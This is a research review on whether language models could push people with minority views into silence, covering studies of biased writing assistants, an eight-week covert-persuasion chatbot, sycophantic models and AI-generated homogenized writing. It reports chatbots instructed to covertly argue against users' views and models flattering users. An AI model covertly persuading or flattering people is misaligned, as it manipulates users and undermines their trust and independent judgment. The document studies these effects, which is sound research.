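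Persuasion also seems to depend on how people see the source. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) used ChatGPT to correct people's mistaken beliefs. When a short message suggested that ChatGPT was biased towards the party a participant opposed, the corrections had 28% less effect, and participants pushed back more.

A plausible reason for the difference is that people who expect a chatbot to try to persuade them can argue back, whereas a suggestion in a half-written sentence looks like something they might have written anyway. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same warning in both settings, and more ordinary explanations are possible. The experiment in which warnings failed divided 1,097 people among four topics and several groups, so it could have missed a reduction in opinion change smaller than half. The warnings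 were also worded differently in the two settings.

Even a warning that works may also make people discount accurate information. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in trust in AI generally, but they tested only models that were trying to persuade, and they call for research on whether people can become more discerning and not just more sceptical. According to Science News, Naaman takes a different approach and writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help. This habit fits what Bhat and colleagues saw in the replays.

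### Models that nobody told to take sides

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and their colleagues deliberately made their assistants one-sided to find out whether such influence is possible. Most people use assistants that their developers haven't told to take a side. Jakesch and colleagues discovered one difference while building theirs. When a writer argued strongly against the side GPT-3 had been told to support, GPT-3 switched to continuing the writer's argument. They had to insert a hidden reminder before the writer's latest sentence to keep it arguing for the assigned side.

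An ordinary autocomplete tool has no such reminder, so it probably follows the writer's position when that position is clear. It would then help people with unpopular views finish their sentences. Its own bias would matter mostly at the start of a text or to undecided writers.

If influence is proportional to the lean, a rough calculation suggests that an assistant whose suggestions split 60 to 40 would shift opinions by about 0.05 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 in the GPT-3 experiment. Of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested, 86% supported the assigned side and 8% were balanced, so at most 6% opposed it, a net lean of at least 80 points. A 60-40 split has a net lean of 20 points. Researchers would need thousands of participants to detect an effect that small. The proportionality is a guess, and on issues where preference training has made a model's answers almost uniform, its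 default lean could be nearly as strong as the one in the experiment.

Direct tests of default models have so far used conversations. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared the positions of 43 models with those of American legislators, judges and voters. Models that looked moderate overall often held strongly partisan positions that cancelled out, liberal on some issues and conservative on others. In a preregistered experiment, voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards its position.

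This average combines two very different results. When the researchers told a model to argue one side, it shifted opinions by more than 10 points compared with conversations without that instruction. Without the instruction, they detected no persuasion, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect they had decided in advance to count as meaningful. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that a default lean alone persuades users, although each voter had only one conversation.

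Conversations with default models can still change what people think. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked in *DeliberationBench* whether these changes resemble those people make after careful discussion with one another. Their standard was the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

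The researchers took proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting, climate policy and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 people to talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The models had only minimal instructions to act as discussion partners, and a control group talked to them about travel. After about ten minutes, 44% of those who had discussed a proposal said that their views had changed. On a scale from 0 to 10, people's answers differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots. Some of that is noise, since people rarely give the same answer twice on an eleven-point scale.

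The average shifts tended to go in the same direction as those in the deliberative polls, but in the control group they did not. A change of mind is therefore not in itself a sign of manipulation. If a user learns how a carbon tax works and comes to support it, the model has informed them as a good briefing booklet would. For the spiral of silence, though, the reason for a shift matters less than whether it makes people's opinions more alike.

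The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points after people deliberated with one another in the deliberative polls, but rose by 0.11 points on the political questions after people talked to a model. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican also narrowed in the polls, but not after the conversations with models. The increase in spread was not clearly larger than in the control group, so the safest reading is that default models did not make opinions converge. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible cause, since a model that agrees with everyone leaves their differences intact, but they did not test this.

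The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though people rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. So users cannot count on a different chatbot to shift their opinions the other way, and if default models did push everyone in one direction, having several companies in the market would offer little protection.

The shifts in this experiment are compatible with the null result of Aldahoul and colleagues, who measured movement towards each model's own political position, whereas Hewitt and colleagues measured movement in any direction. People can learn something from a model without adopting its politics. In addition, about half of the proposals concerned how chatbots should behave, a subject on which few people have settled opinions.

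### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion outside the laboratory, where people are not guaranteed to hear the message. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice input and a phone version, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks to get used to it, 3,160 people entered the main experiment. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against the views of 1,422 of them on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Its instructions were to raise the subject only where it fitted, at most once per conversation, and to make its case in a sentence or two. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation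 about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert arguing by a chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one conversation with a chatbot that was openly trying to persuade moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one survey question as if it were a ballot proposal for $1,500 a month. The covert chatbot shifted about 1 voter in 100, with a margin of error that includes zero, and the open conversation shifted 21 in 100. The open conversation moved opinions by about half a point on a five-point scale, much as the one-sided assistant did for views of standardized testing. So writing a single essay with a biased assistant may change opinions about as much as a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot.

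The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone to encounter its arguments, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for all groups. Even so, 40% of the people assigned to the covert chatbot never saw it mention basic income, and it did so in only about 3.4% of their conversations.

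The estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who encountered the arguments, so rarity was not the only reason it was small. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings met the arguments more than twice as often as people with few, but their opinions shifted no more. The passages on basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is weakly persuasive, and several together do not seem to be strongly persuasive.

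Even with this restraint, people who used the covert chatbot were a little more likely than the control group to say that their chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and a little less willing to recommend it. A company that pushed harder would risk losing customers.

The experiment is a good guide to deliberate manipulation, but a less exact one to a default lean. A model with a default lean does not steer conversations toward an issue, but when a user raises one, its answer may be as long and as full of arguments as the open conversation was. How often this happens depends on the user. Velez and colleagues cite a count by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, which found that about 5.75% of Americans' conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, someone with ten conversations a week would have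 about 30 of these a year. Most people probably have far fewer and a small group far more, and that group is likely to be politically engaged and hard to persuade.

The participants in this experiment also did not write essays with a one-sided autocomplete tool. Such a tool is present whenever its user writes about politics, so it does not have to wait for an opportunity to influence them. No experiment of similar length has followed people who write with one, so the half-point effect measured in the laboratory is an upper guess at the tool's effect in daily life, and nobody knows how much smaller the true effect is.

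### How long the shifts last

The co-writing experiments surveyed people soon after they wrote, so they cannot show whether the shifts last. The best evidence on duration comes from a pilot that Velez and colleagues ran before their main experiment. They encouraged participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. On an index of five survey questions, people with the favourable version moved 0.17 standard deviations towards its position. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for another five weeks, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

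One of the five questions asked whether scientists agree that social media harms mental health. The effect on that answer lasted longer than most, at about 0.1 standard deviations for eight weeks, before it too became statistically insignificant. This was the only question about what other people think, so it comes closest to measuring the opinion climate. However, it concerns scientists rather than the public, and the effect on one question out of five may have lasted longer by chance.

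If persuasion fades over two months, a lasting change in public opinion would require repeated exposure, which people could get by using the same assistant every day. But in the main experiment, weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the covert chatbot's influence over the eight weeks. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the end to see how long the effects on views of basic income lasted, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, they also didn't measure how long the much larger shift from the open conversation lasted.

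### People who began in the minority

For the hypothesis to hold, models must move more people from the minority view to the majority view than the other way round. None of these experiments set out to compare people who began in the minority with people who began in the majority.

The closest evidence on whether people in the minority are easier to sway is a breakdown that Velez and colleagues made after seeing their results. Among their participants, 33% opposed basic income, 7% were neutral and 60% supported it. The covert chatbot moved opponents 0.057 standard deviations towards support and supporters 0.022 towards opposition. In the open conversation, supporters moved more than opponents (0.42 against 0.22). The covert result may only mean that arguments for basic income were easier to slip in than arguments against it. The open conversation results don't suggest that people in the minority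 are easier to sway. But the chatbot argued against everyone's view, whereas a model with a default lean would challenge one side and reassure the other.

Whether a person agrees with the model probably matters more than whether they agree with the public. Havin and Kleinman found that people often changed their answers after talking to a partner who disagreed with them, and mostly kept them when the partner agreed. If a model always voices the majority view, only people in the minority face that disagreement. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 adults favour the death penalty, the model argues for it with everyone, and one in twenty people who disagree with the model changes sides. Two of the 40 opponents switch, and the split becomes 62 to 38, even though opponents are no easier to persuade than anyone else.

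Two findings suggest that the number would be smaller. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, people's opinions shifted less when a model argued against their party. In the social media experiment, writers who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions.

Researchers could test this with data from Williams-Ceci and colleagues, who recorded participants' opinions on four issues weeks before the writing task. They could group participants by whether most Americans shared their initial view, then compare how much each group's opinions changed. To learn whether anyone's opinion changed because they felt outnumbered, researchers would also have to ask participants before and after writing what they thought most Americans believed.

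## Whether language models make people with minority views keep quiet

Language models can accelerate a spiral of silence only if some users keep a minority view but stop voicing it. Those users would have to take a model's answer as a sign of what most people think, and then speak less to other people about their view because the answer made it seem unpopular.

Researchers have had people talk to a model and then either guess others' choices or argue with a stranger. No published experiment appears to have measured both in the same participants, or to have checked whether those participants then posted their opinion in public. The available evidence comes from related studies, most of which were designed to answer other questions.

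### Reading an answer as a sign of the opinion climate

Someone who asks a chatbot whether the death penalty is justified usually gets arguments rather than poll results. She has to infer from their order, length and tone which view is normal, and she may not bother. She could take the answer as an expert's judgment or as the company's opinion, and she wouldn't learn much from either about what her neighbours think.

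Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, came closest to measuring this inference. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a pool of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before choosing. Afterward, they guessed what percentage of other participants had chosen above a certain amount, and could earn 25 cents for a guess within five percentage points of the actual figure.

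After an ordinary chat, people with opposite leanings made guesses about other people's choices that were 0.11 standard deviations closer together than without one. Conlon and Schwardmann take this to mean that participants treated the chat as informative about others' choices. But the chat also brought participants' own choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and people tend to expect others to choose as they do, so the guesses may simply have followed the choices. Participants were also guessing about strangers in a paid study, which is very different from guessing what a country thinks about abortion.

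Researchers know more about messages that state a consensus outright. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message that scientists agree on a fact raised people's perception of scientific consensus by 0.55 standard deviations (reported as g, which is similar to d), but raised their own belief in the fact by only 0.12.

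In the meta-analysis, people's perceptions of what others think changed more than four times as much as their own beliefs. If models' answers work similarly, they could change what a user thinks others believe while hardly changing the user's own opinion, and an experiment that measured only opinions would miss this effect. The comparison is loose, however, because the messages described scientists rather than the public, and the meta-analysis did not cover whether anyone spoke less afterwards.

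These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people a model might silence. Suppose an answer lowers people's estimate of support for their view by 0.55 standard deviations, and that the average correlation of .10 between perceived support and speaking up is entirely causal. Willingness to speak would then fall by 0.055 standard deviations, or about 3 percentage points if half of these people would otherwise have spoken. In a town with 40 opponents of the death penalty, about one more would keep quiet. The 0.55 figure is generous, because readers learn less about public opinion from a set of arguments than from a sentence announcing a consensus. But people may ask a model about the same issue many times, which could increase the effect.

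A user who asks a model directly what others think gets a clearer indication of their views, though it may be wrong. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared models' answers on behalf of various social groups with those of real people. The models consistently overestimated how common a group's main opinion was. A Catholic grandmother who asks what others like her think about abortion might be told that nearly all of them share the same view, when a third do not.

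Models can also estimate the opinion climate well. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that they can predict how much support for climate action people around the world believe there is. When people underestimate support for their own view, a model that quoted a sound poll would work against a spiral of silence.

Accurate answers could silence people too. Some people who really are in the minority may speak up only because they overestimate how many others agree with them. If a model corrected that mistake, they might speak up less.

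#### Changing whom people hear from

A model can also affect the opinion climate indirectly, by changing which people a user listens to. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated how far they believed a political statement, read three responses to it and could then revise their rating. In one group, all three responses came from other participants, while in the other, one came from a bot that gave accurate information in a style tailored to the reader. Participants then chose three accounts to follow, and the cycle ran three times.

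About 70% of those who met the bot followed it at least once, and over half of these kept following it throughout. They also followed people whose beliefs were closer to the bot's. On a scale where 0 is fully accurate and 4 is as wrong as possible, the people they followed, excluding the bot, averaged 1.55, compared with 2.02 in the group without a bot.

In this case, the shift was towards the truth. A bot with a political lean might cause a similar shift towards its own side, which would surround its followers with people who share that lean and make other views look rarer. Proma and colleagues did not test this, and they used true or false claims rather than moral positions.

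AI summaries above search results might also make people with minority views keep quiet, since a reader may take a summary as a digest of the whole web. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw such summaries moved towards the summary's side on four debated topics, and their attitudes moved more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle. The reported effects on people's attitudes, intentions and support for policies are evidence that their own opinions shifted, but they don't show what people thought the public believed.

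### Speaking to a person after speaking to a chatbot

The closest experiment on the second step is *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studied 83 students. Each student discussed with a chatbot whether economic growth can help protect the environment. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5, always disagreed with the student, always agreed, or gave arguments on both sides. The students then discussed the same question by text with a research assistant following a script, who disagreed with them for about ten minutes and gradually worked towards a consensus.

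After the conversation, 59% of participants whose chatbot had opposed them had changed their stated position, compared with 31% after a balanced chatbot and 33% after an agreeable one. The paper's summary describes both differences as significant, but its test results support only the comparison with the balanced chatbot. Even that result is fragile because each group had fewer than 30 people.

The conversations with the human partner are more relevant to silence. People whose chatbot had agreed with them expressed agreement with the partner in 49% of the exchanges, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. Open disagreement was about equally rare in all three groups, at 11% to 14%. The people contradicted by a chatbot gave way to the partner least often, which is evidence against the idea that such contradiction makes people feel outnumbered and timid.

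That is weak evidence against self-silencing, because over half of the contradicted group had just changed position, and the partner then argued against whatever they now believed. Song and colleagues also treated 502 exchanges from 83 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Most importantly, participants could not stay silent, because the discussion ended only when both sides agreed. Song and colleagues did not report what participants thought the public believed.

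Language models could also lead people to keep quiet without affecting their sense of the opinion climate. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers had people discuss a personal situation with either a flattering or a neutral AI. They then asked participants how much effort it would take to be understood by a particular person they knew, and whether the AI conversation had been enough. They concluded that flattery makes talking to people feel like more effort. Someone with an unpopular opinion who has already had a sympathetic hearing from a chatbot may feel less need to raise it with friends, even if they don't fear disapproval.

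### Three situations

Whether the two steps could happen depends on who is listening, so it helps to follow one view through different settings.

A woman who opposes the death penalty in a town that favours it might ask a chatbot about the subject at home. Because no one else is listening, she may well be franker with it than with a neighbour. The chatbot's answer could affect what she later says to other people. The effect would probably be smaller at a family dinner than with a new colleague or in an unfamiliar forum, where she has no better evidence of how people will react to her view.

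Now suppose she asks a model to draft a comment for the local newspaper's website. She has already decided to speak, and a fluent draft might make her more confident, or at least make her sound it. But the draft may be milder than her opinion. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulated a social network in which an AI that leaned towards supporting abortion rewrote the posts of 60% of users. The long-run average opinion moved in the same direction, and moved further when the simulated users were less stubborn. How much real people's opinions would move is an open question.

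Posting the softened comment would be closer to preference falsification than to self-silencing. *Silence and Noise* (2026), a study of self-censorship on social media, separately models whether people stay silent and, among those who post, how far their posts depart from what they think. Participants expressed their opinions less and conformed more on topics that people saw as more polarising.

In a meeting, both steps could happen within minutes. Suppose eight colleagues are deciding whether to close a branch office, and three of them are against it. The manager reads aloud an AI summary of everyone's written comments: "The team broadly supports closure but has some concerns about timing." Each opponent now has evidence about the opinions of the colleagues whose disapproval would hurt them most, and knows that everyone else heard it too. If each would object only with an ally, all three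 may keep quiet. Each would have learned about the other two if the summary had reported three objections.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that language models tend to under-represent people with minority views in summaries, though the gap was small. But nobody seems to have tested whether hearing such a summary affects who in a group speaks afterwards.

Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Antecedents and Consequences of AI-Induced Silence*, use "AI-induced silence" to mean that people contribute less once AI output enters a team's discussion. They propose three causes: fear of being judged, a workplace where people already hold back, and agreement between a person's thinking and the AI's output. They expect familiarity with the tool to strengthen all three. They also expect the results to include less willingness to share knowledge and more apathy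 about the task.

The first two causes resemble Noelle-Neumann's account. Agreement suggests a different kind of silence, presumably among people who see no need to repeat what the AI has already written, and those people are not a minority. The paper is a short proposal based on a survey of professionals who have used AI in team discussions. Its abstract gives hypotheses but no results.

### Models that speak up for the minority

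More researchers have tested the opposite possibility, that an AI can make dissent easier. In Asch's line experiments, a single dissenter made people much less likely to conform, and an AI might serve as that dissenter.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) put 96 people into groups of four. Three played senior staff, and one played a junior who favoured a different option, such as a more ambitious candidate for promotion. The seniors also decided whether the junior deserved a bonus. Some groups had an AI that posted its own counterarguments every eight turns. In others, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own to hide their source.

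On a seven-point scale, juniors rated their overall experience 4.92 on average when the AI made its own counterarguments and 3.79 without any AI. One said that the AI's dissent made them feel less conspicuous. With the private channel, which was meant to protect juniors most, their rating fell to 2.92, and their sense that it was safe to disagree fell from 4.25 to 3.17. Juniors watched seniors dismiss ideas that the juniors had sent privately for the AI to voice. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

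The counterarguments improved juniors' experience, but juniors sent about as many messages in every condition. Groups chose what the seniors wanted about 80% of the time. An earlier experiment with 48 people, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), also found that AI counterarguments made groups more satisfied, especially the outnumbered members. But researchers in both studies assigned people a minority opinion for an hour, and someone who has opposed abortion for thirty years may respond differently.

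Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, drew on the spiral of silence to predict that people with unpopular views would feel freer to join in if a bot introduced missing arguments. In two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people, small groups discussed for ten minutes whether doctors should use AI. Three times, the bot asked whether they had considered an argument that nobody had made.

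Participants in groups with the bot used a wider range of arguments. In the first experiment, these groups averaged 16.2 distinct arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, the averages were between 16.2 and 17.4, compared with 15.4. Some of the increase may come from replies to the bot, since an argument counted whether a participant raised it or responded to it. Participants also tended to feel that discussions with the bot represented people's views less well.

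Vuk and colleagues found no effect on how evenly people participated, but their measure was unlikely to detect one. They divided each person's number of comments by the group's average. These ratios average exactly 1 in any group, whether everyone comments equally or one person writes every comment. If they compared average ratios between conditions, as the reported regressions suggest, the difference had to be close to zero, so their prediction about silence is still untested.

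Two other experiments suggest that AI can draw in people who would otherwise say little. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an AI facilitator raised the participation of the least active group members and brought out more information, although the groups made no better decisions. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), 221 students discussed topics in nine online threads over four days. Without AI participants, 63% of students received no reply to anything they wrote, compared with between 21% and 27% when AI participants were present.

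The students' own comments also became more varied, with an average similarity of 0.30 to 0.31 instead of 0.40. This happened even though AI comments were much more alike than human ones in the researchers' simulations. A reply doesn't necessarily mean agreement, but it gives people who expect to be ignored one less reason to stay quiet. Neither experiment looked separately at people with unpopular opinions, so those who started commenting may have been mostly shy members of the majority.

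### An agreeable machine

The main objection to the hypothesis is that a chatbot cannot isolate anyone and tends to agree with whoever is talking to it. Someone with a rare view may find it easier to talk to than their neighbours.

The first part of the objection is weaker than it seems, since television could not shun anyone either. There is also some evidence that people yield to machines directly. Song and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), in which users tended to conform when several chatbots presented similar arguments. Participants rated separately whether the chatbots had persuaded them and whether they had felt obliged to agree. The distinction matters because someone can take several voices on one side as evidence without fearing any of them.

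The evidence for the second part, that models side with the user, is strong. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (*Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, 2024) gave five chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets about subjects such as abortion, feminism and climate change. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios from 1.6 to 6.2.

More recent models still tend to support the user's existing view. Conlon and Schwardmann found that 62% of the considerations their ordinary chatbot raised supported the way the user was already leaning. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, some released in 2026, and every one gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. They found no upward trend in this tendency since 2024.

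Yet talking to this agreeable chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. The gap between their choices shrank by about a fifth, although 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had expected it to grow. A more flattering version, in which 77% of the considerations raised supported the user, removed most of this effect but did not push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect flattery and discount it. Even a model that mostly agrees with someone may draw them towards the middle, because more than a third of the considerations the original chatbot raised pointed the other way.

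Long conversations also change the model's position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 266 people either read a model's statement on one of 50 controversial topics or debated the topic with a chatbot. The participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved substantially towards theirs. Both changed more when the chatbot had personal information about the participant. Personal stories were the most likely to shift either side's position.

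A model's answers will probably become more sympathetic to a minority position as a person argues for it, but the person has to reveal the position first. Someone who is nervous about an opinion may begin with a neutral question and see only the default answer.

#### Bolder or misled

A language model that agrees with people who hold minority views might embolden them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people consulted an AI about conflicts with others. Those who received flattering answers were more confident that they had been in the right, by 1.04 points on the researchers' rating scale in live conversations, and less willing to repair the relationship. If the same happens with political opinions, talking to the model would make dissenters more willing to speak and less worried about giving offence, which would slow a spiral of silence.

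The study compared a flattering AI with one that did not flatter, so it does not show whether people became surer than they would have been without any AI. A quarrel with a friend also differs from holding an unpopular view on immigration. And in the experiment by Song and colleagues, people whose chatbot had agreed with them were more accommodating towards the next person who disagreed, which does not suggest that they had become bolder.

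A model's agreement might instead mislead people about how common their views are. If the model would also have agreed with the opposite view, its agreement is no evidence of how many people share theirs. Jiang and colleagues warn that users who fail to notice how far a model has adapted to them may overestimate its neutrality. Someone might conclude that their view is widely held because a seemingly neutral model, trained on a vast amount of text, agreed with it. They might then voice the view at work, meet strong disapproval, and be more reluctant to speak the next time.

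Language models flatter people in the majority too. If a model emboldens 60 supporters and 40 opponents of the death penalty equally, a listener in the town hears more people speak, but the same ratio of supporters to opponents.

There is more evidence that flattery emboldens people than that it misleads them about how many others agree, though most of it comes from personal disputes. The little evidence on perceptions of others goes against the misleading effect. If flattery convinced people that everyone shared their leaning, participants' guesses about other people's views in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment should have moved further apart, but they moved closer together. Both effects could still occur in different people, depending on whether they recognise flattery.

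### An experiment that would decide the matter

Several weeks before a decisive experiment, researchers would survey American adults about a range of moral issues on which good national polls exist. From the respondents, they would recruit people who hold a position that fewer than half of American adults share, along with people on the majority side of the same issues. The experiment needs both groups because a chat might satisfy anyone's wish to talk, so only an extra drop in willingness to talk among people with minority views would point to self-silencing.

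The researchers would then assign participants at random to one of four groups:

- One group discusses the issue with a current model that has no special instructions.
- Another does the same, but the model adds an accurate poll figure for the person's own position.
- A third looks the issue up with an ordinary web search that shows no AI summaries.
- The last talks to the model about something unrelated.

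The search group would show how many people keep quiet when they rely on the sources they used before chatbots. In the two groups that discuss the issue with a model, half the participants would state their opinion first and half would start with a neutral question. This would separate the effect of the model's default answer from the effect of sycophancy.

Afterwards, participants would estimate what percentage of American adults and what percentage of a particular online forum's members share their view. They would earn money for accurate estimates, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's study. Half of the participants should make these estimates only at the end, since being asked might make people think about being outnumbered.

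About a week later, participants would be invited to comment on several topics in that forum, where other members know them by a lasting account name. The researchers would record whether they posted on the issue and, if so, how far the post differed from their private opinion, two outcomes that *Silence and Noise* distinguishes. Participants would then give their private opinion again. A cheaper substitute for real posting is to ask people for permission to publish their answers under their own names, as researchers have done with Americans' views on trans athletes and race.

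If talking to the model made people with minority views silence themselves, they would give lower estimates of support for their view than the search group and post it less, but still hold it in private. If their private opinion had changed instead, the model would have persuaded them. If they posted less but their estimates of support stayed the same, something else would be the cause, perhaps a feeling that talking to people is too much effort. If the poll figure raised both their estimates and the number of posts, that would be good evidence that they had kept quiet because they underestimated support for their view.

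About 50 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the first step if a model's answer changed people's estimates of public opinion as much as the consensus messages changed perceptions of science. Detecting the second step would take about 5,200 people with minority views in each group if posting fell from 50% to 47%, the size of drop suggested by the rough estimate for the town.

A smaller study could still test for a large effect. Participants would post to people they know, about an issue that affects their own lives. If the correlation of .34 found in such settings is causal, the drop would be about 9 points, which researchers could detect if each group had about 440 people with minority views.

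## What happens to public writing when many people use the same models

Testing the fourth premise requires looking at what people write, because models that draft or edit much of that writing could narrow public expression without persuading or silencing anyone.

Suppose 20 opponents of the death penalty write to their town's newspaper with help from the same assistant. If the assistant homogenized style, the letters would have the same vocabulary, tone and sentence length. If it homogenized arguments, nearly all the letters would warn about executing an innocent person, and none would mention the cost of appeals or a brother in prison. If it homogenized stance, some letters would be neutral, or milder than their writers' views.

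If 20 people use the same model to write letters to a newspaper opposing executions, the letters may become alike in style, arguments or stance. If only the style converges, readers can still count 20 opponents and see their different reasons. If the arguments converge, readers count 20 opponents but see only one reason, and someone who opposes executions for a different reason won't find it expressed in the paper. If the stances drift towards neutral, readers count too few opponents. Only arguments and stance bear directly on minority positions, but the largest studies have measured style, which a computer can easily score in any number of texts.

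### Style

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed over 880,000 texts from seven datasets in three studies. They scored the complexity of each text's writing and tracked the variance of the scores across texts.

In one test, researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini were told to polish them with neutral instructions, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. The variance usually fell, by 21% to 50% in the results the researchers highlight, though it rose in one of the twelve main combinations of model, instruction and source. The models largely kept the content. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95. But this scale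 is coarse, because a text with its conclusion reversed still shares nearly all its subject matter with the original.

To see whether the same thing had happened in public writing, the researchers compared trends in variance before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using Reddit stories, computer science abstracts and articles from the local news site Patch. The trend bent downwards after the release in all three. Only the news articles showed an immediate drop, and the abstracts had already been converging for years.

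The researchers then estimated AI use with a program that detects machine-written text and tested whether it predicted variance in later months. It did for the stories and the abstracts but not for the news articles, which had the only sudden drop. The result for the stories is also weaker than it looks, because the test required estimating about 40 numbers, one for each of the previous 20 months of both AI use and variance, from about 60 months of data. ChatGPT had been available for only 24 of those months.

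Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, found no such convergence in 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers. The papers cover every year of the conference from 1982 to 2026. Vocabulary became more varied. Papers began to share more phrases in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but this sharing had returned to its historical level by 2026. Words typical of chatbots, such as "delve", peaked around 2024 and then faded. The researchers conclude that models sped up a long drift towards denser prose but did not start it.

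Political discussion provides another null result. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) retracts an earlier finding that ChatGPT had narrowed conservative speech on Reddit more than progressive speech. The original measure of variety depended on comment length. A measure without this flaw found no such narrowing in six million comments from two forums. The two camps did become more alike, but only before ChatGPT arrived. The author warns that other studies make some of the same methodological choices.

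The difference between the rewriting test and the public record may be partly because models edit only some public writing. Kosch and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of editing by a model in late 2024. If editing cuts the variance among those papers by 35% and the other 78% stay as they were, the variance of all the papers together falls by only about 8%. Edited papers may also differ from the rest on average, which adds variance. If the two averages are half a standard deviation apart, the fall shrinks to about 3%. Style could therefore narrow a good deal among people who use models before anyone could detect it in a whole journal or forum.

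#### Clues about the writer

Style can still affect the opinion climate, because readers use it to guess who is speaking. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict authors' party from 710 texts from Congress. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the programs labelled Republicans as Democrats more often, and their score on a standard measure of accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.59, where random guessing would score 0.49. If human readers made the same mistake, they might underestimate how many Republicans were speaking. They might also take an argument more seriously because it seemed to come from their own side. The study tested only programs, so neither effect is established.

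The same thing could happen to writers whose culture is scarce in the training text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha in which AI suggestions pulled people's writing towards Western styles and removed cultural nuances. A writer in Lagos who accepts such suggestions might keep every opinion she started with. But if she drops a proverb, or an appeal to what her elders would think, she may lose part of her argument too. The change in style would then also change the content, and a view that is common in her country would become harder to find in English text.

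### Arguments

A 2024 experiment by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He gave early evidence that co-writing with a language model narrows arguments as well as style. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in the experiment wrote argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on human feedback. The essays written with InstructGPT were more alike in both wording and content. We would expect this result if preference training narrows a model's answers and writers then copy them.

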